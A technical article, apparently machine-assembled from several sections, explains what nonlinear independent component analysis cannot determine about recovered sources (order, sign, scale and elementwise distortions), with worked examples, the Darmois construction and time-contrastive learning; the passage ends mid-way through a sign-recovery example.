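# What nonlinear independent component analysis leaves undetermined: the order, sign and scale of recovered sources

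## Sources, mixtures and what it means to identify them

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of statistical methods for recovering hidden variables, called sources, from measurements that mix them. An unknown mixing function f turns the sources s = (s_1, ..., s_n) into an observation x = f(s), and the task is to undo f using only x. In linear ICA, f is multiplication by a matrix. In nonlinear ICA, f can be any smooth invertible function, which suits many more kinds of data but leaves more undetermined. Even when recovery goes as well as theory allows, the order, sign and scale of the sources remain unknown.

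The standard introduction to ICA is the cocktail-party problem. *Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) describes two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. If the weights were known, we could recover the voices by solving two equations in two unknowns, but the weights are unknown. ICA gets around this by assuming that the voices are statistically independent, so that the value of one at a given instant carries no information about the value of the other. Electrodes on a scalp pose the same problem, since each records a mixture of several components of brain activity.

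### Three changes that leave no trace

Take the mixing matrix that Hyvärinen and Oja use for illustration:

x_1 = 2·s_1 + 3·s_2
x_2 = 2·s_1 + 1·s_2

The column (2, 2) holds the weights of the first source in the two microphones, and the column (3, 1) holds those of the second. When s_1 = 1 and s_2 = 2, the microphones read 8 and 4. The table below shows three ways to alter the sources and adjust the matrix to match.

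| Change | Columns of the matrix | Sources | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) and (3, 1) | 1, 2 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Double s_1, halve its column | (1, 1) and (3, 1) | 2, 2 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Flip the sign of s_2 and of its column | (2, 2) and (−3, −1) | 1, −2 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Swap the sources and their columns | (3, 1) and (2, 2) | 2, 1 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

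The readings agree at every other instant too, so a longer recording is no help. Independence is no help either: if two voices are independent, so are one voice doubled and the other reversed. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, a survey with full proofs of the linear theory, puts all three changes into one identity, As = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹s). Here P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the sources, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of non-zero multipliers, some of which may be negative. (A source can also trade a constant shift with the microphones' offset. Subtracting the averages disposes of that.)

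Practitioners fix the scale by convention, giving every source a variance of one. This leaves the sign undetermined, because a source and its negative have the same variance. In Hyvärinen and Oja's demonstration, the estimated signals had reversed signs, and they call this ambiguity insignificant in most applications. That seems fair for a voice, since a recording sounds much the same with its polarity reversed. It is less fair when someone plans to interpret a higher or lower value of the source as more or less of some quantity.

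### Why non-Gaussian sources leave only these freedoms

Other matrices might also fit the data, including some whose "sources" are blends of the real ones. If the sources are Gaussian (bell-curved), there are many such matrices. The joint density of two independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and unit variance depends only on s_1² + s_2², the squared distance from the origin, so rotation does not change it. The blends (s_1 + s_2)/√2 and (s_1 − s_2)/√2 are therefore also independent Gaussians of unit variance, and a matrix that first undoes the blending produces the same observations. The same is true for rotations by any other angle, so the data do not determine which pair corresponds to the speakers.

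If the sources are instead uniform between −√3 and √3 (a range that makes the variance one), their joint values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, so when one blend takes its largest possible value, the other must be zero. The blends are therefore not independent. The mixing matrix above turns the original square into a parallelogram whose edges are parallel to the matrix's columns, so the shape of the data cloud determines the columns except for their signs and order.

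The general theorem comes from Comon (1994), *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*. If the mixing matrix is invertible and the sources are independent and non-constant, with at most one Gaussian, then any two solutions differ only in the order, sign, scale and shift of the recovered sources. If the sources are also required to have mean zero and unit variance, only their order and sign remain undetermined.

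Forré derives this from an older result about columns. Suppose two matrices, each with its own independent sources, explain the same observations. Then every column of the second matrix is proportional to some column of the first, unless that column's source is Gaussian. If no source is Gaussian, every column of the second matrix is therefore a rescaled column of the first. Two columns of the second matrix can't match the same column of the first, because the columns of an invertible matrix are never proportional to each other. So the matrices differ only in the order of their columns and a multiplier on each. If one source is Gaussian, its column could mix some of the Gaussian signal into another source, but the two sources would then share a component and could not be independent. The argument fails with two Gaussian sources, because a rotation can mix them and leave them independent. Wang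 and Seigal (2026) state that linear ICA is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

"Non-Gaussian" here covers any departure from the bell curve, including some that common algorithms miss. Many of these algorithms rely on excess kurtosis, a statistic based on fourth powers that is zero for a Gaussian variable. It can also be zero for a non-Gaussian one. Forré's example is a variable that equals −a or a with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise zero. Excess kurtosis therefore provides no information for recovering such sources, even though, by the theorem, the data determine them. Identifiability does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will recover the sources.

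With unit variances, the signs and order of the n sources are still undetermined, which leaves 2^n · n! possible answers. That is 8 for two sources, 3,840 for five and about 3.7 billion for ten. The number is finite, and every one of these answers keeps the sources separate. In the Gaussian case there is a continuum of answers, and almost all of them mix the sources.

### The terms for what data cannot settle

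A model consists of a mixing function and a distribution for the sources. Its equivalence class is the set of all models that give the same distribution of observations, so no amount of data can distinguish them. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) relates the members of a class by indeterminacy transformations, which are the changes of the sources that lead from one model to another. For mixing functions f_a and f_b in the same class, the transformation is f_b⁻¹(f_a(s)). In the second row of the table, f_a takes the sources (1, 2) to the readings (8, 4), and f_b⁻¹ takes those readings to (2, 2), so the transformation doubles the first source.

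A model is identifiable up to a set of transformations if any two versions of it that fit the data perfectly differ only by a transformation in that set. Linear ICA with unit variances is thus identifiable up to permutations and sign flips. Xi and Bloem-Reddy use "strong identifiability" only for the case where each observation has one possible set of source values. These definitions assume unlimited data, so an identifiability theorem alone doesn't establish how accurately the sources can be recovered from a thousand samples.

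The remaining ambiguity also depends on what the model assumes about the sources. Factor analysis, an older statistical method, has the same linear form as ICA but assumes Gaussian sources with unit variance. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that this fixes the scale of the sources, since doubling one would change its variance. The sources can still be rotated without changing the distribution of the data. ICA rules out these rotations by excluding Gaussian sources, but it leaves the scale undetermined because it doesn't otherwise specify the source distributions.

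### Loudness, brightness and a curved mixing function

Independence alone is not enough to identify the sources when the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. The theorems that Forré surveys therefore require something more, most commonly an auxiliary variable u, which is an extra observed quantity such as a time segment, a class label or an experimental condition. The sources are independent given u, so p(s | u) = p(s_1 | u) · ... · p(s_n | u), and their distributions change with u. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, give the intuition that when u is a time segment, the recovered coordinates must be independent within every segment, which imposes far more constraints than independence over the whole recording.

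With enough such variation, the sources can be separated up to a permutation and an elementwise invertible transformation, which applies a one-to-one function to each source on its own, s_i → h_i(s_i). In linear ICA, h_i can only multiply the source by a constant. A matrix can compensate for a doubled source by halving a column, but only a nonlinear mixing function can compensate for a cubed source, because that requires taking a cube root.

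Suppose the observations are short film clips, and two sources vary from clip to clip: the loudness of the soundtrack and the brightness of the picture, both positive numbers. A learned unmixing function returns two recovered coordinates,

y_1 = −ln(brightness)
y_2 = loudness³

| Brightness | y_1 | Loudness | y_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.69 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | −1.39 | 3 | 27 |

This is a complete success by the standard of the general theorems, because each coordinate depends on one source and loses nothing about it. But the order has changed, brightness is reversed, and equal steps in loudness have become steps of 7 and 19. None of these changes can be detected from the data. If f(loudness, brightness) produces the clips, then so does the mixing function that takes the cube root of y_2, computes e to the power −y_1, and passes the results to f. For example, a clip with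 loudness 2 and brightness 4 has the coordinates (−1.39, 8), which the new function turns back into 2 and 4 and then into the same clip.

Anyone who interprets a learned feature faces this situation, usually without a table of true values to consult. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain neural networks by their internal workings, now regard identifiability as a prerequisite for reliable interpretation. Someone who looked at a few clips could correctly connect y_1 with brightness but wrongly assume that a high value means a bright picture. A second training run could fit the data equally well but return the square of brightness in the other position, with high values now meaning bright pictures.

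### Scoring a recovery

When researchers test a method on synthetic data they do know the true sources, and they need a score that overlooks the freedoms the theory permits. The usual one is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to work by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. One computes the correlation of every true source with every recovered coordinate, drops the signs, pairs sources with coordinates one to one so that the average is as high as possible, and reports that average:

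MCC = max over π of (1/n) · Σ_i |corr(s_i, y_π(i))|

Here π runs over the permutations. The score lies between 0 and 1, and *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) still uses it in this form. The maximum makes the score independent of the sources' order, and the absolute value makes it independent of their signs. Rescaling a source doesn't change the size of its ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but a nonlinear distortion can lower it. For nine clips that combine each loudness in the table with each brightness, the correlation is 0.97 between loudness and its cube and 0.98 in absolute value between brightness and its negative logarithm, so a recovery that is perfect apart from these distortions scores about 0.97. With Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, it scores exactly 1. Joshi and colleagues therefore use the Pearson version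 for theorems that leave only order and scale undetermined, and the Spearman version both for those and for theorems that leave an elementwise distortion.

Joshi and colleagues also found that a high MCC can be poor evidence that the sources have been recovered. They built the recovered coordinates by hand, so any error had to come from the score. When the true sources were strongly correlated, coordinates that blended all of them scored as high as 0.97, no worse than the perfectly separated film clips. This happens because a mixture of sources that rise and fall together tracks each of them. Coordinates that kept only one source out of ten scored 1.0, because the score counts only matched pairs. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples, because the matching step picks the largest of many chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once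 the number of coordinates exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples, and they recommend reporting a random encoder's score next to that of the trained one.

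## Two kinds of ambiguity: mixed sources and rescaled sources

In the film-clip example, the method recovered loudness cubed and brightness reversed, each in its own coordinate. That separation depended on an auxiliary variable. If the clips are independent samples and we know nothing else about them, a method can return coordinates that are exactly independent but still mix loudness with brightness. An auxiliary variable that changes the sources' distributions enough rules out such mixtures, but each source's scale can still be distorted.

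### Independent coordinates that mix the sources

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that the problem always has infinitely many solutions when nothing restricts the mixing function. The standard way to build one is the Darmois construction, which turns any observations with a smooth, positive joint density into independent coordinates, whatever process generated them. The version that Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) give in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* works with percentiles, written as fractions between 0 and 1. For two readings x_1 and x_2 it has two steps:

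1. Replace x_1 by its percentile among all clips, y_1 = P(X_1 ≤ x_1).
2. Replace x_2 by its percentile among the clips that share the same x_1, y_2 = P(X_2 ≤ x_2 | X_1 = x_1).

Percentiles have a uniform distribution. Step 2 ranks each clip only against clips with the same x_1, so y_2 is uniform within every such group and is therefore independent of x_1, and hence of y_1. With a third reading, y_3 would be the percentile of x_3 among clips that share both x_1 and x_2, and so on. The steps are also reversible, because y_1 determines x_1, and x_1 and y_2 together determine x_2. The reversed procedure is a mixing function that reproduces the data exactly from independent uniform "sources".

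To see what these sources can look like, suppose that loudness and brightness are independent and that each has the exponential density e^(−s) on the positive numbers. Let the readings be

x_1 = loudness + brightness
x_2 = brightness

The joint density of the sources, e^(−loudness − brightness), depends only on their total. Among clips with the same total, brightness is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and x_1, and its percentile is x_2/x_1. The construction gives

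y_1 = 1 − (1 + x_1)·e^(−x_1)
y_2 = brightness / (loudness + brightness)

| Loudness | Brightness | x_1 | x_2 | y_1 | y_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

So y_1 measures the total and y_2 measures brightness's share of it. They are independent, but changing either source alone changes both y_1 and y_2, as the first row shows when compared with each of the others.

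Gresele and colleagues point out that the order of the readings is arbitrary and that a different order yields a different solution. If we start with x_2 here, the coordinates are 1 − e^(−brightness) and 1 − e^(−loudness), which separate the sources. Both orders produce independent uniform coordinates, so independence gives no reason to prefer the order that separates the sources. Linear ICA would have separated them, because these readings are weighted sums of non-Gaussian sources. It can do so only because it excludes the curved mixing function that the other order requires.

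There are many more solutions than possible orders. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) notes that a linear transformation of the readings before the first step gives another set of independent coordinates with no simple relation to the original. Since y_1 is a function of x_1 alone, any single reading can be mistaken for a rescaled source. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call this case absurd. They add that non-Gaussianity can't help as it does in linear ICA, because an elementwise function can give a coordinate any distribution. Gresele and colleagues observe that the construction works even when the true sources were dependent, so finding independent coordinates is not evidence that independent sources exist.

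### Turning the sources into Gaussians and rotating them

The Darmois coordinates are uniform, and one might hope to reject them by knowing how the true sources are distributed. This doesn't work either. Gresele and colleagues describe a map that mixes the sources and leaves their joint distribution exactly as it was. Let F_i(s_i) be the percentile of source i, and let Φ be the function that turns a standard Gaussian value into its percentile. The map first replaces each source by its percentile and each percentile by the matching Gaussian value. It then rotates the Gaussian values and retraces the first two steps backwards:

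a(s) = F⁻¹(Φ(R·Φ⁻¹(F(s))))

Here R is the rotation, and F and Φ act on each coordinate separately. The table shows three points as they pass through the map when the sources are uniform between 0 and 1 and the rotation is 45 degrees.

| Sources | As Gaussian values | After rotation | Back on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.90, 0.50 | 1.28, 0 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.82, 0.82 |
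| 0.90, 0.90 | 1.28, 1.28 | 0, 1.81 | 0.50, 0.97 |

Only the first source changes between the first two rows, and only the second changes between the last two, but both outputs change each time. The outputs are still independent and uniform, because rotation preserves the intermediate Gaussian distribution. If a mixing function f reproduces the data from these sources, then applying a first and then f also reproduces the data, with the same source distributions.

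Linear ICA avoids the rotation problem by excluding Gaussian sources. This does not help when the mixing function is nonlinear, because a nonlinear rescaling can make any continuous source Gaussian. A rotation of n sources has n(n − 1)/2 free angles, or 45 for ten sources. The angle can also vary with distance from the origin, because a round Gaussian cloud stays the same when each circle within it turns by a different amount. Setting the angle to zero outside some ring could mix the sources in one region and leave them separate elsewhere. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, call any map that leaves the source distribution unchanged a "measure preserving transformation". They state that smooth maps of this kind that mix the coordinates exist whenever the sources have a smooth density.

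All of this applies to samples without further structure. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen writes of the 1999 result that the solution is highly non-unique "if the data has no temporal structure". Temporal structure helps because blends of the sources that are independent in one time segment can be dependent in another. Suppose that two independent Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in one segment, while in another s_1 has variance 4 and s_2 still has variance 1. The blends (s_1 + s_2)/√2 and (s_1 − s_2)/√2 are independent in the first segment, but in the second their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. If the segments vary enough, every map that mixes the sources produces dependent outputs in at least one segment.

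The segment labels work because they add information that the observations lack. An auxiliary variable computed from x alone would not work. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example x_1 = s_1 + s_2 with u = x_1. Once u is fixed, s_1 equals u − s_2, so the sources are not independent given u and the model's central assumption fails.

### Why an elementwise change leaves no trace

Let f be the mixing function, s the sources and u the auxiliary variable. For each source choose a smooth one-to-one function h_i whose inverse r_i is also smooth. Now define new sources and a new mixing function:

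t_i = h_i(s_i)
g(t) = f(h⁻¹(t))

Then g(t) = f(h⁻¹(h(s))) = f(s) = x. Each observation and its value of u are the same as before, so the distribution of x given u is unchanged. The new sources are also independent given u, because h_1(s_1) contains the same information as s_1, which contains none about the other sources once u is known. Theis and Gruber (2004) describe a simple case in *Separability of analytic postnonlinear blind source separation with bounded sources*. They study sensors that each record a weighted sum of the sources and then distort it. If each sensor receives a single source, the readings are independent with or without the distortions, so a search for independence can't identify the distortions.

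A theorem could still exclude the new model if it violated some other assumption. The theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner has one further substantial assumption, "variability", which requires u to alter the source distributions in sufficiently diverse ways. In detail, it requires certain differences between values of u to be linearly independent, and those differences involve the first and second derivatives of the log-densities. Write q_i(s_i, u) for the log-density of s_i given u. The log-density of t_i given u is

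k_i(t_i, u) = q_i(r_i(t_i), u) + log |r_i′(t_i)|

The last term corrects for the way h_i stretches or squeezes the scale, and it doesn't involve u. When we subtract the log-densities at two values u_0 and u_1, it cancels:

k_i(t_i, u_1) − k_i(t_i, u_0) = q_i(r_i(t_i), u_1) − q_i(r_i(t_i), u_0)

Suppose loudness has an exponential distribution with mean 1 in one segment and mean 2 in another. At loudness 2, the two densities are 0.135 and 0.184. Cubing the loudness moves this point to 8 and divides both densities by 12, the slope of the cube function at 2, which gives 0.0113 and 0.0153. The ratio of the second density to the first is 1.36 on both scales.

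The derivatives do change, but in a harmless way. Let D_i be the difference on the original scale and E_i the difference on the new one, so that E_i(t_i) = D_i(r_i(t_i)). By the chain rule,

E_i′ = r_i′ · D_i′
E_i″ = r_i″ · D_i′ + (r_i′)² · D_i″

where the derivatives of D_i are taken at r_i(t_i). This is a linear map from the pair (D_i′, D_i″) to the pair (E_i′, E_i″), with determinant (r_i′)³. The determinant is never zero, because r_i and its inverse are both smooth, so the map is invertible. It is also the same map whichever values of u we compare. Invertible linear maps keep linearly independent vectors linearly independent, so the variability condition holds for the new model exactly when it holds for the old one.

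(The smoothness requirement does exclude some one-to-one functions. Cubing is fine for loudness, which is positive, but not for a source that passes through zero, where the cube root has infinite slope. The function s + s³ works everywhere.)

Both models therefore satisfy the assumptions of a theorem that requires only a smooth invertible mixing function, independence given u and variability, so the theorem can't be used to determine which model is true. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that their method recovers the sources up to elementwise invertible transformations. Any stronger result needs a further assumption that some of the distorted models violate, such as source distributions that are fixed in advance.

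### The overlap of two sets of transformations

Xi and Bloem-Reddy give a general account of where such freedoms come from. A model specifies which mixing functions it allows and which source distributions it allows, and each choice determines a set of transformations of the sources:

- The mixing functions allow every transformation of the form f_b⁻¹(f_a(s)), where f_a and f_b are two functions in the model.
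- The source distributions allow every invertible transformation that turns one distribution in the model into another, or into itself.

They prove that the model's indeterminacy transformations are exactly those in both sets. Suppose that f_a with source distribution P_a gives the same observations as f_b with P_b. If we draw sources from P_a and apply f_a and then f_b⁻¹, we get sources with distribution P_b, so the combined map f_b⁻¹(f_a(s)) belongs to both sets. Conversely, let A be a transformation in both sets, so that A(s) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(s)) and A turns P_a into P_b. Then f_b(A(s)) = f_a(s), and the two models produce the same observations. The proof requires mixing functions that are invertible and share the same range.

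| Model | Allowed by the mixing functions | Allowed by the source distributions | In both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Invertible matrices | Maps that preserve the standard Gaussian | Rotations and reflections |
| Linear ICA, with averages subtracted | Invertible matrices | Maps between sets of independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian | Permutations and non-zero multipliers |
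| Nonlinear ICA, independent samples | Smooth invertible maps | Maps between sets of independent sources | Elementwise changes, permutations and many mixtures |
| Nonlinear ICA with enough variation in u | Smooth invertible maps | Maps that keep the sources independent for every value of u | Elementwise changes and permutations |

In factor analysis, doubling a source is in the first set only, while rotating the sources by a single angle is in both. Rotating each circle of the Gaussian cloud by a different angle preserves the distribution, but no matrix can undo it, so it is in the second set only. In linear ICA, doubling a source is in both sets, and by Comon's theorem no matrix that mixes the sources is in both. Cubing a source is also in linear ICA's second set, and it is excluded from the first only because the mixing function must be linear.

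Nonlinear ICA drops the assumption of linearity and allows every smooth invertible mixing function. The first set therefore excludes no transformations of interest, and only assumptions about the source distributions can rule them out. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that when data come from several known environments, a transformation must be allowed by the source distributions in each one, so an extra environment can remove transformations but never add any. Elementwise changes remain possible however many environments there are, provided that the model leaves the shape of each source's distribution open. Restricting the mixing functions can remove these changes, because f followed by a compensating distortion may no longer be allowed. Restricting the source distributions can also remove them, because a distorted source may no longer fit the model. Either restriction can also exclude the process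 that generated the data.

### Order, direction and scale

Buchholz and colleagues write the remaining freedom as an increasing function h_i for each source, followed by a permutation that may also reverse signs. For the earlier film-clip coordinates, y_1 = −ln(brightness) and y_2 = loudness³, the increasing functions are the logarithm and the cube, and the permutation swaps the two sources and reverses the sign of the logarithm.

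This split is possible because a continuous one-to-one function on an interval must either increase throughout or decrease throughout. Suppose that, for three brightness levels a < b < c, h(b) is larger than both h(a) and h(c). Because h is continuous, it takes any value v that is below h(b) but above the other two at least twice, once between a and b and again between b and c. Two brightness levels then share one coordinate value, so h is not one-to-one. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out an h(b) smaller than both. So h(b) must always lie between h(a) and h(c). If h rose between one pair of levels and fell between another, three of those levels would break this rule.

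Direction is thus a single binary choice for each source. If y_1 is lower for the brighter of two clips, then it decreases with brightness over the whole range. It also does so at every loudness, because an elementwise transformation of brightness does not depend on the other source. There are 2^n · n! possible combinations of order and direction, the same number as in linear ICA with unit variances.

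Nonlinear ICA loses much more information about scale than linear ICA does. Instead of one positive number per source, which the unit-variance convention fixes, a whole increasing function per source is unknown. A convention of replacing the recovered coordinates with their percentiles would remove this freedom too, because all increasing distortions would lead to the same numbers. But a percentile only ranks a clip among the other clips in the data, and doesn't recover the original units of loudness.

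### Sources with gaps in their range

The argument about direction needs a range without gaps, and some sources don't have one. Suppose that brightness lies between 0 and 1 in night scenes and between 2 and 3 in daytime scenes, and never in between. Consider the coordinate

y = brightness for night scenes
y = 5 − brightness for daytime scenes

This function is one-to-one and is continuous wherever there are data. It rises with brightness at night and falls with brightness by day, so an interpreter who checked the direction on night scenes would be wrong about the daytime ones. The two pieces can also swap places, which puts every night scene above every daytime scene. Two pieces allow 2 orders and 4 combinations of directions, giving 8 possibilities, compared with 2 for a single piece. Three pieces allow 48. In the extreme case, where a source takes only k separate values, any of the k! relabellings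 is allowed and direction has no meaning.

Requiring the function to be continuous and one-to-one across the gap as well would bring back the binary choice, but no observation could test that requirement. Buchholz and colleagues define identifiability only on the support of the sources (the range where data occur) because the data can't determine how a function continues beyond it.

Gaps in the support can also affect the order of the sources. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) distinguishes local disentanglement, in which each coordinate responds to just one source at each point, from global disentanglement, in which that source is the same everywhere. If the support is path-connected, meaning that any two of its points are joined by a path inside it, a coordinate can't switch from one source to another. Hyvärinen and colleagues use the same reasoning in their proof. The matrix of the coordinates'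 derivatives with respect to the sources has one non-zero entry in each row, and its entries vary continuously. For the non-zero entries to change places, the matrix would have to become singular at some point, which can't happen if the map from sources to coordinates is smoothly invertible.

When the support is in separate pieces, no such path exists. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) constructs an example in which the permutation differs between pieces. With film clips, let loudness be uniform between 0 and 1, and let brightness be uniform within each of its two pieces. Now define

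y_1 = brightness, y_2 = loudness for night scenes
y_1 = loudness + 2, y_2 = brightness − 2 for daytime scenes

These coordinates are independent and have the same distributions as the original sources, but y_1 represents brightness at night and loudness by day. An auxiliary variable would often reveal this swap. If loudness stopped being uniform in some segment while daytime brightness stayed uniform, y_2 would have different distributions at night and by day, so it would depend on y_1, whose value shows whether it is night or day. The reversed daytime scale is harder to detect because it is an elementwise change, which leaves the sources independent for every value of u.

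*Interaction Asymmetry* points out that a connected support does not always guarantee global disentanglement, and adds a condition called aligned-connectedness to guarantee it. The problem can arise when the sources are dependent. Suppose that dark clips come at every loudness, while bright clips are either very quiet or very loud. On a chart with brightness on the horizontal axis and loudness on the vertical, the possible clips form a letter C. A coordinate could respond only to brightness at every point and still stretch the scale differently along the two arms, because no path of constant brightness connects them. Its value for a bright clip would then depend on whether the clip was quiet or loud. This cannot happen if the sources are independent and their ranges have no gaps, because the possible combinations then fill a rectangular box.

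## Time-contrastive learning and how the sign is lost and regained

Changes between time segments can rule out solutions that mix the sources, but that alone gives no way to compute the right solution. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) provided an algorithm, time-contrastive learning, and a proof that it works. Its auxiliary variable u is the index of a time segment. The algorithm often returns something like the square of each source. Since 2 and −2 have the same square, this loses information that an elementwise invertible transformation would keep, and recovering the sign requires a separate argument.

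### From naming segments to unmixing

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Cut the time series into T segments, for instance of equal length, and label each data point with the number of its segment.
2. Train a neural network to name the segment from a single data point x.
3. Discard the output layer and keep the last hidden layer, h(x), which has as many units as there are sources.
4. Apply linear ICA to h(x).

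The network receives each data point without its neighbours, so it can only use differences between the segments' distributions. It will often pick the wrong segment, because similar data points occur in many segments. These errors don't invalidate the proof, which relies on the probabilities the network gives to the segments and not on which segment it picks.

The proof assumes that the sources are independent within each segment and that their densities have the form

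log p(s_i | u) = λ_i(u)·q(s_i) − log Z_i(u)

This is an exponential family with one sufficient statistic, q. The number λ_i(u) changes from segment to segment, and Z_i(u) makes the density integrate to one. A Gaussian source with zero mean and changing variance has q(s) = −s²/2, and λ is one over the variance. A Laplacian source, whose density is proportional to e^(−λ|s|), has q(s) = −|s|.

The network's output layer computes a score w_u·h(x) + b_u for each segment and turns the scores into probabilities. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Only differences matter, so we can set the score of segment 1 to zero. If the segments are equally long, Bayes' rule makes the true ratio of probabilities equal to the ratio of the densities of x. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best classifier therefore satisfies

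w_u·h(x) + b_u = log p(x | u) − log p(x | 1)

The density of x depends on the sources and on the mixing function:

log p(x | u) = Σ_i log p(s_i | u) + log |det J(x)|

Here J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the unmixing function f⁻¹. Like the correction term for a rescaled source, its determinant doesn't depend on u, so it cancels when we subtract:

w_u·h(x) + b_u = Σ_i [λ_i(u) − λ_i(1)]·q(s_i) + c_u

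where c_u is a constant for each segment. Let L be the matrix whose row u holds the differences λ_i(u) − λ_i(1), with one column per source. If L has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, we can solve these equations for the q(s_i):

q(s) = A·h(x) + d

A is a constant matrix and d is a constant vector. A must be invertible, because otherwise some weighted sum of the q(s_i) would be constant, and that can't happen when each source varies independently of the others.

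The first row of L is zero, so n sources need at least n + 1 segments. Some segments may share a distribution, as long as enough of them differ. The cancellation also works without a classifier. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, subtract the log-densities of two models that fit the same data and again find a linear relation between their sufficient statistics.

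### Two Gaussian sources in three segments

Suppose two Gaussian sources with mean zero have variances (1, 1) in the first segment, (4, 1) in the second and (1, 4) in the third. The values of λ are then (1, 1), (1/4, 1) and (1, 1/4), and the rows of L are (0, 0), (−3/4, 0) and (0, −3/4). The two columns are not multiples of each other, so L has full column rank. The best classifier satisfies

w_2·h(x) + b_2 = (3/8)·s_1² − 0.69
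w_3·h(x) + b_3 = (3/8)·s_2² − 0.69

where 0.69 is the logarithm of 2, the factor by which the standard deviation grows. The table gives the resulting probabilities for four data points.

| Sources | Score of segment 2 | Score of segment 3 | Probabilities of segments 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 |
| 2, 1 | 0.81 | −0.32 | 0.252, 0.565, 0.183 |
| −2, 1 | 0.81 | −0.32 | 0.252, 0.565, 0.183 |
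| 1, 3 | −0.32 | 2.68 | 0.061, 0.045, 0.894 |

To produce these probabilities from x, the network has to undo the mixing function far enough to compute both squares. If the variances had instead risen together, as (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), the columns of L would be equal and the classifier would need only s_1² + s_2². Rotating the sources doesn't change that sum, so it could not distinguish them from a rotated version, which is the same problem that Gaussian sources have.

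Even with the original variances, the hidden layer need not hold the two squares separately. It could compute s_1² + s_2² and s_1² − s_2², and the output layer could recover (3/8)·s_1² by giving each a weight of 3/16. This mixing is the unknown matrix A in the theorem, which the algorithm's last step, linear ICA, is meant to remove. The squares suit linear ICA in one respect, because q has an upper bound and so q(s_i) can't be Gaussian.

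But the squares also have to be independent over the whole recording, and in this example they are not. Over the three segments together, each square has mean (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, while their product has mean (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3, so their covariance is 3 − 2·2 = −1. Independent outputs must be uncorrelated, so linear ICA can't return these squares, even though the theorem holds. Adding a fourth segment with variances (4, 4) makes the covariance zero, because each variance of one source then occurs equally often with each variance of the other, and the mean of the product becomes 2.5·2.5 = 6.25.

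Hyvärinen and Morioka deal with this in the published version of their first corollary, which requires the λ_i(u) to be random and independent between sources, a condition missing from their preprint. In their 2019 paper on auxiliary variables, Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the theorem left open whether the linear mixture was a limitation of the algorithm or of the data. Khemakhem and others later characterised the remaining transformation without requiring independence over the whole recording.

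### Getting the sign back

In the table, the sources (2, 1) and (−2, 1) lead to identical probabilities. A Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric in every segment, so the sign of s_1 doesn't help the classifier identify the segment. This is worse than the sign ambiguity of linear ICA, which leaves one choice per source for the whole recording, because here the sign is lost separately at every data point. With 20 sources, more than a million combinations of signs (2^20) share the same features.

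The sign is lost because of the symmetry, which other kinds of change in a source's distribution avoid. If the mean of a Gaussian source with unit variance moves from 0 to 1, the log-density ratio is s − 1/2, which preserves the sign of s. For sources that change in both location and scale, Hyvärinen and Morioka suggest two sufficient statistics, −max(s, 0) and −max(−s, 0), so the network needs two features per source.

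Their second corollary shows that the data determine the sign even in the symmetric case, up to one choice of sign per source. It applies whenever q is a strictly monotonic function of |s|, as in the Gaussian and Laplacian examples. The argument uses the observations as well as the features. Since f is invertible, the source values (2, 1) and (−2, 1) produce different observations, although their squares are the same.

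Take the mixing function

x_1 = s_1 + s_2²
x_2 = s_2

The observations with s_1 = 0 lie on the curve x_1 = x_2². The source s_1 is positive to the right of this curve and negative to the left.

| Sources | Observation | Recovered s_1² | Side of the curve | Signed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 4 | Right | 4 |
| −2, 1 | −1, 1 | 4 | Left | −4 |
| 0.5, 2 | 4.5, 2 | 0.25 | Right | 0.25 |
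| −0.5, 2 | 3.5, 2 | 0.25 | Left | −0.25 |

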